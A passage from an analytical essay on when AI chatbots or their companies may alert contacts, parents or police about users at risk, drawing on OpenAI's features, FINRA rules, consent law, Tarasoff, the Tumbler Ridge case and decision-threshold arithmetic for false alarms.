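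Wilcox makes a more basic objection in an earlier radio report, *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026). She calls the feature a small step in the right direction but says it puts responsibility back on the user. She would rather see AI companies work with existing services such as 988, the American crisis line, so that a trained counsellor could join the conversation right away. This would address two of the main weaknesses of relying on a friend, who may be asleep or not know what to do. But the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were split over an immediate handoff to a human, so a counsellor who joined without asking might drive some users away. ChatGPT could get consent first by asking, "Would you like a counsellor to join us?"

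Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Trusted Contact works. Raila told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. There are no public figures on how many people have enrolled, how many alerts OpenAI has sent, how often reviewers meet the one-hour aim, or what happened to users afterwards. The American Psychological Association advised OpenAI on the feature, and the association's chief executive pointed to evidence that social connection protects people in distress. That makes the idea plausible, but having close friends is different from having a company text one of them. OpenAI could learn a good deal by offering the feature at sign-up to a random group of new users and comparing their outcomes with those of other new users.

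### Alerts to parents

OpenAI launched alerts for teenagers' parents in September 2025 and later extended the idea to adults with Trusted Contact. The two differ in who has control, as the table shows. Details of the parental alerts come from OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| | Trusted Contact | Parental alerts |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | An adult invites a contact, who accepts | A parent or a teenager invites the other, who accepts |
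| Alerts | The purpose of the feature | On by default once they link their accounts |
| Trigger | Possible serious risk of suicide | Serious self-harm concerns, or a ban over conversations about violence |
| Warning to the user first | Yes | Not among the steps OpenAI lists |
| If the user leaves | OpenAI tells the contact | OpenAI tells the parent |
| When it ends | When either side leaves | When either side unlinks, or the teenager turns 18 |

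An adult's own consent justifies an alert to her contact, but for a teenager the justification is mostly the parent's authority. The teenager agrees to link the accounts, but the parent controls the alerts and, at launch, could opt out of them. A teenager who wants privacy can unlink the accounts, but the parent is notified and she has to explain why. When she turns 18, the parent's authority ends and the alerts stop. If she still wants someone to be alerted, she has to set up Trusted Contact herself.

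The parent's authority also affects how far the company thinks it can err on the side of alerting. OpenAI accepts in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it will sometimes raise a false alarm, but argues that it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. That is easier to defend when the law already expects the parent to look after the child, but harder if the parent is the reason for the teenager's distress, since OpenAI lets each teenager link with only one parent or guardian at a time and the teenager may not have been free to choose which.

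Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) described a similar system in July for conversations with Meta AI. The system covers parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, at first in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. A dedicated AI system flags references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person reviews each flagged chat. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. Instagram had already begun alerting supervising parents to a teenager's repeated searches for terms associated with suicide or self-harm, as Ortutay (2026) reported in February.

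Meta is building a way to contact emergency services about users of any age who seem at imminent risk, but it announced no feature that lets adults choose someone to alert. Some adults would welcome a text to their sister but dread a visit from the police, and Trusted Contact at least lets them arrange the text.

### Trusted contacts at brokerage firms

American brokerage firms have worked for years with contacts chosen by their customers, and they can also delay payments. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for these firms under government supervision, introduced both measures to protect customers from financial exploitation. They took effect on 5 February 2018, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11*.

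Rule 4512 requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when a customer of any age opens an account. The firm can call that person if it loses touch with the customer, worries about her health or suspects that someone is exploiting her. The contact gains no power to trade in the account or make decisions for her.

Rule 2165 lets the firm hold a payment or a securities trade. It applies to customers aged 65 or over, and to younger adults whom the firm reasonably believes to have an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022) also requires the firm to reasonably believe that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so, or has tried or will try to.

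A hold proceeds as follows:

- Within two business days, the firm tells the trusted contact and everyone authorized to use the account. It can leave out anyone it reasonably believes is involved in the exploitation.
- The hold lasts up to 15 business days at first, and the firm can extend it to 25.
- The firm can add another 30, for a total of 55, if it has reported the matter to a state regulator, a state agency or a court and still believes that there is exploitation.
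- A state agency can ask the firm to continue beyond that.

Fifty-five business days is about eleven weeks. FINRA added the last 30 of those days in 2022, when it also extended holds to trades, not just payments (JD Supra, 2022).

Under these rules, a customer who names a contact agrees only that the firm may talk to that person, not that it may place a hold. The firm can place one even if she never named anybody, because the rule itself protects the firm, and her objection does not end the hold. Only staff in supervisory, compliance or legal roles may place, extend or end one. Firms may also restrict a whole account if they have a way to let through legitimate payments such as regular bills, much as Dana's directive exempts her rent.

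FINRA lets a firm withhold an alert from a customer's trusted contact if the firm suspects that person of stealing from her. This exception is the part of FINRA's approach that OpenAI could most easily copy.

### How well the brokerage rules work

In a 2024 survey cited in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02*, 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Among those who had not, 81% did not recall anyone asking them to, though some may have forgotten or opened their accounts before 2018. Brokerage firms have a legal duty to ask, yet more than half of their customers have no contact on file. ChatGPT did not ask Lim when she signed up, so its "good adoption" could easily mean a far smaller share. The survey also suggests that the simplest remedy is to ask people, since 49% of those without a contact said they would be willing to name one.

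There is less evidence about holds. When FINRA surveyed firms in 2020, about 53% of those that responded had been unable to resolve a case within 25 business days, which was then the maximum length of a hold. Among firms with cases that ran longer, about 59% said these took 51 to 100 business days on average. These figures don't measure how many holds prevented a theft or blocked a payment that the customer had good reason to make. FINRA acknowledges that customers may miss opportunities and may see a hold as an imposition on their autonomy, but it could not estimate the size of these effects.

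FINRA nevertheless wants to let firms delay more transactions, and for longer. In August, it filed proposals with the Securities and Exchange Commission that would raise the maximum hold from 55 to 145 business days, or about seven months, when the authorities need more time (FINRA, 2026). Firms could also call a trusted contact an "emergency contact", a term customers may find more familiar. A new "speed bump" rule, Rule 2166, would let firms delay a transaction for customers of any age if they reasonably believe it involves fraud. FINRA first proposed a limit of five business days for these delays, partly out of concern for customers' autonomy, but the version it filed allows ten. The filing was still pending when FINRA published its agenda in October.

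Fraudsters usually tell the customer to hurry. The speed bump is meant to give the firm time to talk to her away from the fraudster and persuade her not to go ahead. NASAA (2026), an association of state securities regulators, supported stronger protection but asked for clearer guidance on how firms should verify and use trusted contacts, and on what counts as a reasonable belief.

None of these rules would slow Dana's spending, because they cover brokerage accounts and she buys things with a card. Even if she sold her investments during a manic episode, Rule 2165 would not apply unless someone was exploiting her. FINRA considered extending the rule to customers whose capacity has declined but who are not being exploited. It received too few comments on the question to decide.

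There is good reason to treat the two situations differently. When a fraudster deceives a customer into making a transfer, the instruction is only partly hers, and a delay may let her make the decision for herself. Dana's purchases are her own idea, and nobody has lied to her. To hold her money for eleven weeks over her objections, a company would need authority from her or from the law, and her directive allows seven days at most. Some brokerage firms already have customers agree, when they open an account, that the firm may delay transactions it suspects are fraudulent. A bank could offer Dana a similar clause for manic spending, provided that she chose it separately rather than accepting it as part of the general terms.

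## When may anyone act without the user's consent?

FINRA's rules let a brokerage firm hold a customer's payment even if she objects. Suppose Dana, who has written no directive and named no trusted contact, tells her assistant that she wants to die and that it must not tell anyone. Anyone who acts now needs a justification other than her consent. Medicine and law recognize four: an emergency, a loss of capacity, danger to others, and a statutory duty.

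### Emergencies and lost capacity

The court in *Canterbury* allowed doctors to treat a patient without consent if she is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent, and if the harm of waiting is imminent and worse than the harm the treatment might do. Even then, the doctor should try to reach a relative if there is time.

This exception relies on presumed consent, so it doesn't apply when the doctor knows the patient would refuse. In 1979 Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at an Ontario hospital after a car crash. Her purse held a card saying she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood in all circumstances. Dr David Shulman gave her transfusions anyway and may well have saved her life. She sued him, and in 1990 the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld her award of $20,000.

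An assistant can rarely use the exception, because a user who is typing is conscious and able to answer. The clearest case where it applies is when a user writes that she has taken an overdose and then stops replying.

If a user lacks the capacity to make a decision, someone else has to make it. English law protects a carer who acts without consent if they took reasonable steps to check the person's capacity, reasonably believe the person lacks it, and act in the person's best interests. The carer must also consider the person's past and present wishes and look for a less restrictive option. An assistant would struggle to meet the first condition because capacity is hard to assess through chat.

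Many people who want to die still have the capacity to make their own decisions. Psychiatric detention laws, including England's, often allow doctors to detain such a person after examining her, because of her disorder and the danger she is in, whether or not she has that capacity.

### Mill's bridge

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to use force on her. But he thought that a passer-by could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. Stopping him does not really infringe his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose. Mill made exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thought.

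The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism permits interference with a dangerous choice if it is substantially involuntary, for example because the person is confused or misinformed. It also permits brief interference to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism permits interference even with a fully voluntary choice, on the ground that it is bad for the person making it. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism.

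He also required stronger evidence of voluntariness when the possible harm was grave and irreversible. Critics reply that this allows hard paternalism in practice, since anyone who dislikes a choice can set the standard so high that nobody meets it. The objection has some merit, and a soft paternalist can answer it only by considering how the person is deciding and setting aside how bad the decision looks. To judge whether Dana's spending is voluntary, a soft paternalist would consider the sleeplessness and racing thoughts and disregard the price of the sofa.

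Soft paternalism somewhat supports an assistant asking Dana a question or holding a payment overnight, because she loses little if she had already thought things through. It gives much less support for messaging her family, because nobody can take the message back.

### The Tarasoff rulings

Mill's limits on force do not protect people who threaten others. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her, and the psychologist's superior ordered that no further action be taken. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

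Her parents sued, and in 1974 the California Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to warn a person whom a patient threatens. After protests from the profession, the court reheard the case and in 1976 replaced that duty with a more flexible one. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning her, calling the police or taking some other step. People generally have no duty to control what others do, so the court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the majority wrote. Justice William Clark dissented, predicting that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hold back, and that more violence would follow.

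States adopted different rules. California's legislature limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. The Texas Supreme Court refused in 1999 to create a duty, so a Texas therapist may tell the police or medical staff but does not have to. In 2016 Washington's Supreme Court extended the duty to anyone the patient might foreseeably harm, even if the patient has named nobody. The economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across states and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn had raised them by about 5%. That fits Clark's prediction, but so few killers are in therapy that an effect of this size is hard to believe.

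In California, the *Tarasoff* duty does not extend to suicide. In 1978 the parents of a young woman who had killed herself argued that her psychiatrist should have told them of the danger. An appeal court ruled that *Tarasoff* covered violence against other people and did not require therapists to break confidence when patients endangered only themselves.

### What OpenAI reports to the police

Similarly, OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Automated systems first flag conversations about possible violence. Trained staff then read them in context and send the most serious ones for a deeper investigation with structured criteria.

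If a user seems likely to harm herself, ChatGPT gives her crisis resources, encourages her to contact a professional or someone she trusts, and in the worst cases tells her to seek emergency help. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not automatically refer these cases to the police, out of respect for privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that September that the company would try to reach the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

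Mill would recognize the distinction between risk to oneself and risk to others, since the target of an attack never agreed to the risk. The same person can pose both risks, because some people who plan to kill others also intend to die.

Police can also approach the company first. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) allows the company to answer an official request without the usual legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The policy covers danger to "a person", which includes the user. So OpenAI might help police find a suicidal user after her sister called them, although it would not have called them itself.

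The assistant has no authority to report anyone. The 2025 Model Spec told models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example. If two of its fixed rules conflicted, the model was to do nothing by default. OpenAI worries in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if models chose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's idea of the social good. Mowshowitz found the October 2026 Spec similar to the old one in practice.

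### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself there.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had considered whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). They did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account.

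British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision, according to a South Korean lawyer's column on the case (정, 2026, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*).

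O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the same account to the police. The company no longer requires a user to mention a target, a method and a time before it treats a threat as imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help to judge difficult cases. It had begun making these changes some months before the letter, so the shooting was not the only cause. After meeting Canadian ministers, it also promised to set up a direct line to the country's police and to get better at detecting banned users who return. Altman later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

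The province claims in its filing that one telephone call could have prevented the killings. Whether that is true depends on what Van Rootselaar wrote in June 2025 and what officers would have done about it eight months before the attack. The public will soon know more about her side of the conversations, because a federal judge in California ordered on 3 December that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and the passages about weapons (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had fought to keep the logs sealed.

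### Does a therapist's duty fit a company?

Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company. Still, some of the reasoning in *Tarasoff* applies well to these companies. If reviewers have read a user's messages and concluded that he is about to attack someone, they know what Poddar's psychologist knew, and making a call takes very little effort.

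The rest carries over badly from therapists to AI companies. A therapist sees the patient every week and can ask what he meant, while a company's reviewer reads a transcript, which may be fiction the user is writing, and usually cannot ask anything. The therapist can also change the treatment or arrange a hospital bed, but the company can do little except ban the user or call the police. A ban may make matters worse by ending the only contact in which anyone could see the danger. A therapist who raises one false alarm in a career has done limited harm, but a company with a billion users could send the police to thousands of innocent people at the same error rate.

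The older cases also wouldn't cover many of the people threatened. In 1980 the California Supreme Court found no duty to warn when a young offender, before his release, threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. A threat against a school is similarly vague. A therapist would have no one in particular to warn, but a company could still tell the police.

정 describes a paradox in which a company that screens chats for danger may take on a heavier duty than one that never looks, because it has put itself in charge of the risk. If courts reasoned that way without limit, the easiest way for a company to avoid liability would be to stop screening. A narrower duty would avoid this. The company would have to act once trained staff had judged that a particular user was likely to attack someone, but it would not have to search everyone's conversations.

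Therapists normally explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session, so a patient who makes a threat knows what may follow. Chatbot companies mostly put these limits in policy pages. Stating them plainly at sign-up would at least be honest, though it would not mean the user had consented to a police referral.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg's case tests the other half of OpenAI's policy, because she was a danger only to herself. She died in February 2025. Months later, her best friend looked on Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist called Harry. Chatterjee reports that ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether Rottenberg called it.

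In a *New York Times* essay in August 2025, her mother, Laura Reiley, argued that the chatbot had made it easy for her daughter to hide the danger she was in. Reiley did not claim that it had killed her daughter, and the family has not sued. A human therapist told what Harry was told would have stopped to draw up a safety plan and might have sought to have her admitted to hospital. Reiley asked whether a chatbot should be required to report such danger to someone who could step in, or at least to insist on a safety plan before continuing the conversation.

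The same essay contains the best objection to Reiley's proposal. Reiley suspected that her daughter hid her worst thoughts from her human therapist because she feared being committed. If Harry had been obliged to report her, Rottenberg might have told Harry less too. Telling someone was not enough on its own either. According to the essay, Rottenberg told her parents that she was suicidal two months before she died, but assured them that they didn't need to worry. Reiley told NPR that her daughter never revealed how bad it was.

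A safety plan avoids most of the difficulty of acting without the user's consent. It requires no disclosure to others, and a user who writes down whom she would call has begun to consent to contact with that person. The chatbot could offer a plan repeatedly, but refusing to talk until she completes it would be riskier because she might leave.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Some statutes require particular people to act without consent. American teachers and doctors, for instance, must report suspected child abuse whatever the child or parent wants. Legislators have not given chatbot companies a comparable duty towards distressed adults.

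California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring the user to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many of these referrals they made. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027. These laws do not require the operator to alert anyone else.

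In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but allowed licensed professionals to use it for support tasks. The law contains no rule for what a chatbot must do when it detects that a user is suicidal.

Canada has no law on what an AI company must do when it detects danger, and CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic, blames Parliament for the gap. Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot services to "implement emergency measures in crisis situations" (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). The duties listed there do not include calling the police. Companies would have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police (JURIST, *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*, 2026), and a new commission could issue guidance on when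 to notify them (GALA, *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*). The bill was still in committee on 5 December, with amendments due in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

Fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that heavy penalties and unclear duties would push companies to monitor more chats and report more of them to the police. That seems likely if the regulator punishes missed threats but ignores needless referrals.

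European law instead limits what a company may disclose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which must be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. Another allows the data to be used to protect the vital interests of the user or someone else, but only if the user is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". A woman who types "don't tell my sister" is refusing consent, which is different from being unable to give it. National law can add exceptions, such as Britain's for safeguarding adults whose care needs leave them unable to protect themselves.

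In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally stops providers from disclosing messages but lets them tell a government agency about an emergency that threatens someone's life. It has no matching exception for telling a relative, such as a sister. The Act may not cover ChatGPT, since the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI had not shown that it does.

| Law | Referring the user to help | Telling someone else |
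|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Required | Silent |
| New York, AI companions | Required | Silent |
| Illinois, AI therapy | Silent | Silent |
| Canada, Bill C-34 (not yet law) | "Emergency measures" required, details undecided | Company must disclose its criteria for notifying police |
| GDPR | Silent | Permitted with explicit consent, or to protect life if the user cannot consent |
| US Stored Communications Act (if it applies) | Silent | Government agencies only, in an emergency |

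### When unwanted help does harm

Companies and charities tried to detect suicidal people online long before ChatGPT. In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned Twitter for phrases such as "hate myself". Anyone could sign up, and the app emailed them when someone they followed posted such a phrase. Samaritans did not ask or tell the person who had posted it. Critics, many of whom had mental health problems, pointed out that a stalker or bully could use the app to learn when a target was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended it after nine days and never brought it back.

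Facebook began using AI to find suicidal posts and live videos in 2017, everywhere except the European Union. Reviewers could ask local emergency services to check on the person. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg said that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people. The *New York Times* obtained a few of the police reports. In one, a woman told the officer that she had no thoughts of suicide, and he told her to go to hospital either voluntarily or in custody. He may have been right. Facebook didn't publish how many of the 3,500 had been in danger or what became of them, so the figure shows that it made many calls but not whether they helped.

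A police visit can itself be dangerous. The *Washington Post* found 178 cases between 2019 and 2021 in which American officers shot and killed the person they had been called to help. Those deaths are a tiny share of such calls, but sending an armed officer is still a poor response to someone who wanted to talk.

Involuntary admission to hospital can also do harm. In 2025 Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied people whom doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had evaluated for it. Some doctors admitted far more people than others, and patients saw whoever was on duty, so chance partly decided who was admitted. Among patients on whom doctors might disagree, admission nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. The result does not apply to patients whom almost any doctor would admit, but a company that reports people on weak evidence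 will mostly report people whose need for admission is doubtful.

Some people who fear these consequences hide what they feel. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent mentioned unwanted practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital. Nev Jones and colleagues interviewed 40 young people who had been hospitalised against their will, and found that some had since stopped telling professionals about suicidal thoughts. Both studies relied on people who already had reason to hide something, so neither shows how common this is. They do suggest that an alert can lead a user to stop confiding, both in the current conversation and in later ones.

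### A death cannot be undone

The case for intervening anyway is that people recover from embarrassment, and even from a bad week in hospital, but not from death. The best evidence for it comes from a 1978 study in which Richard Seiden traced 515 people who were stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Few of them had consented to being stopped, and most seem to have gained decades of life.

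Seiden had no comparison group of people nobody stopped, but his finding fits other evidence that suicidal crises often pass. It supports Feinberg's brief interference better than lasting interference. It also concerns people standing at a railing, so nobody had to infer the danger from text.

Intervening can also cause irreversible harm, though. A police visit can kill, a hospital admission may raise the risk of suicide, and someone who learns to keep quiet may die later without anyone knowing she was in danger. A company hears about deaths it failed to prevent, often through lawsuits, but rarely about deaths that followed a needless alert. If it reasons only from the cases it hears about, it will intervene too often.

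The reply is therefore strongest when death is close and the step is small. An assistant can ask Dana directly whether she has a plan, and give her the emergency number even if she told it not to, because neither act takes anything from her. Her words alone would not justify calling the police or her sister. If she writes that she has taken an overdose and then stops answering, no one can ask for her consent, and her situation is close to that of the unconscious patient in *Canterbury*. Staff who know where she is should send an ambulance. OpenAI's policy of April 2026 does not describe calling emergency services for an adult who endangers only herself.

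## How sure should an assistant be before it steps in, and who should decide?

When a user writes that she has taken an overdose and then stops answering, staff have good reason to think she is in danger. Usually an assistant has much weaker evidence, such as a bleak remark or a week of late nights. If it waits until it is certain, it will often act too late, and if it acts on every hint, it will mostly bother people who are fine. Doctors have a formula for a similar problem, deciding on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis.

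### Deriving the threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American doctors, published the formula in 1975. They compared four outcomes, since the patient may or may not have the disease and the doctor may or may not treat her. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain how these reduce to two quantities, which carry over easily to an assistant:

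- **B** is how much better off the user is if the assistant steps in, when the danger is real.
- **H** is how much worse off she is if it steps in, when there is no danger.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. On average, stepping in gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H, so it does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H.

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > H / (B + H).

Suppose that suggesting a crisis line would greatly help a user in danger (B = 9) and slightly annoy anyone else (H = 1). The assistant should then make the suggestion once the probability of danger exceeds the threshold of 10%. At that threshold, nine out of ten users who receive the suggestion will not be in danger, which is acceptable because it will only slightly annoy them.

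Suppose a user is terrified of the police. A police visit might save her, so B is 20, but a mistaken visit would hurt her as much as a needed one would help, so H is also 20. The threshold rises to 20/40, or 50%. In a real crisis, the visit would do more for her than a phone number would, but the assistant needs much better evidence before anyone arranges it.

B is a net benefit, which means subtracting the cost of the intervention itself and allowing for the fact that help often fails. Djulbegovic and colleagues also add the patient's own values. In their version, the threshold is

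(V × H) / (E × M),

where M is the harm the disease would do, E is the share of that harm that treatment prevents, and V is how heavily this patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. If M is 100, treatment prevents a tenth of it and H is 2, a patient who weighs both kinds of harm equally (V = 1) has a threshold of 20%. One who minds the treatment three times as much has a threshold of 60%. Both are being perfectly rational, so a company that applies one threshold to everybody will be wrong for many of them.

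The formula gives meaningless results if "danger" is vague. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. A company could make a related mistake by multiplying the probability that a user has suicidal thoughts by the benefit of preventing a suicide. Most people with such thoughts never attempt suicide, so this calculation would make almost any intervention look worthwhile.

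### When to ask first

Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should test and act on the result.

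An assistant's least burdensome test is to ask a question, such as "Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?" For the user who fears the police, suppose that 80% of people in danger would admit it, 10% of the others would give a worrying answer, and being asked does everyone 1 unit of harm. The assistant should then ask when the probability of danger is between about 17% and 77%. If only half of those in danger would admit it, the range narrows to between 25% and 61%, because the answer is less informative.

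Eric Horvitz of Microsoft applied the same reasoning to software in 1999. His program read people's email and could add meetings to their calendars. It did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on how likely the user was to want a meeting.

### What the formula leaves out

Stepping in can stop people from confiding, including people who were in real danger. If each intervention does extra harm C for this reason, the threshold becomes (H + C) / (B + H). With B = 9, H = 1 and C = 2, it rises from 10% to 30%. Nobody knows how large C is. A company can easily treat C as zero, because it never sees the conversations people decide not to have. For someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT what she hid from other people, the harm could be very large.

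The formula also counts violating someone's wishes as one more harm. It can show that texting a woman's brother would probably help her, but that does not make the text permissible if she has capacity and has said no. The assistant needs authorization separately, and the threshold only helps it decide when to use that authorization.

Finally, someone who considers only the risk of death can set B very high. With B = 1,000 and H = 1, the threshold is about 0.1%. That is lower than the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so the company would be justified in stepping in with every user without reading any of their messages.

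### False alarms among 1.2 billion users

That share comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The table combines these figures with a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

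| | Users in one week |
|---|---|
| All users | 1.2 billion |
| Users who show explicit signs (0.15%) | 1.8 million |
| Correctly flagged (90% of these) | 1.62 million |
| Missed | 180,000 |
| Wrongly flagged (1% of all others) | 11.98 million |

Only about 12% of the detector's flags are right, although it sounds accurate. Its 1% error rate applies to more than a billion people, so false alarms far outnumber real cases. OpenAI illustrates the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

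A flag's 12% chance of being right is just high enough to justify suggesting a crisis line in the first example above, but far too low to justify sending the police to someone who fears them. The 12% figure depends heavily on the invented error rate. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other users, about 57% of its flags would be right.

Mania is even harder to flag correctly. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, so with the same detector, only about 6% of flags for these conditions would be right.

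Even a correct flag shows only that the user wrote something worrying, and most people who do so will not attempt suicide that week. OpenAI also cautions that its estimates may shift significantly as its methods and users change. There seems to be no newer public estimate for all users, whose number has grown by about 50% since October 2025, and no public figure for how often OpenAI's detector is wrong.

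The errors are also unlikely to fall evenly. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. Transluce found that even newer models sometimes struggle with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Transluce tested how models reply, not whether they detect risk, but a detector could also struggle to tell a novelist from someone using a story to talk about herself.

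### What human review changes

Human reviewers act as a second test. Suppose they read all 13.6 million flagged conversations and confirm 90% of the real cases and 5% of the others. About 71% of the remaining alerts would be right, a large improvement, but the reviewers would dismiss 162,000 people who had shown real signs.

No company could review every flagged conversation with a small team. At five minutes each, the work would take about 28,000 full-time reviewers, and a hundred reviewers could read only about one conversation in 280. To rely on a small team, the company would have to make the detector much stricter, and it would then miss many more people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

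OpenAI (2025) says its alerts to parents are rare and may follow when both its system and its trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a child at risk. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such failures.

Reviewers are also less independent than a blood test, because they read the same transcript as the detector and a convincing piece of fiction may fool both. Trained reviewers also disagree with one another. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. Judging danger is a different task, but there is little reason to expect it to be easier.

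### Proposals for user control

The formula separates questions that different people are best placed to answer. The company can measure how often its detector is right, and researchers can study whether a step helps people in danger. But the user knows best how much a mistaken call to her brother would hurt her, which is a good reason to let her set at least part of the threshold.

*Position* proposes that users choose the role the assistant plays. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with her, and a "coach" challenges her when it matters. Each mode would come with a plain description of when the assistant will push back and how it treats risky requests. The assistant would start with a nudge, then challenge the user, and then suggest outside help when the stakes are higher. If it noticed a pattern such as worsening distress or disrupted sleep,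 it could slow the conversation down, name the pattern and ask whether she wanted a different mode. The user could always override the assistant.

These modes would help someone like Dana choose how frank her assistant should be, but not whether it may contact anyone. She could want a coach who argues with her and still want her family left out of it, so she needs a separate setting for each kind of action.

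Users may also want to adjust an assistant's initiative, or how readily it speaks or acts without being asked. Jung and colleagues offer five principles. An agent should match its intervention to what the user is doing, consider what the situation means to her, choose the right time, vary the strength of its intervention, and leave her in control. An agent that suggests rethinking her career while she is filling in a form breaks the first principle. The fourth, varying the strength, is the closest to a threshold because it gives the agent a range of responses instead of a choice between acting and not acting. For example, the agent might give information to a user who doesn't know how to do something, but change her surroundings if they are stopping her.

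Ding and colleagues go further and propose that agents build a model of how each person would fare under different interventions. The agent would then choose a proportionate response within limits set by consent, uncertainty, reversibility and user control. Such a model would in effect estimate B and H for each user. It would need a lot of private information, and its estimate of how much a user minds an intervention would be a poor substitute for asking her.

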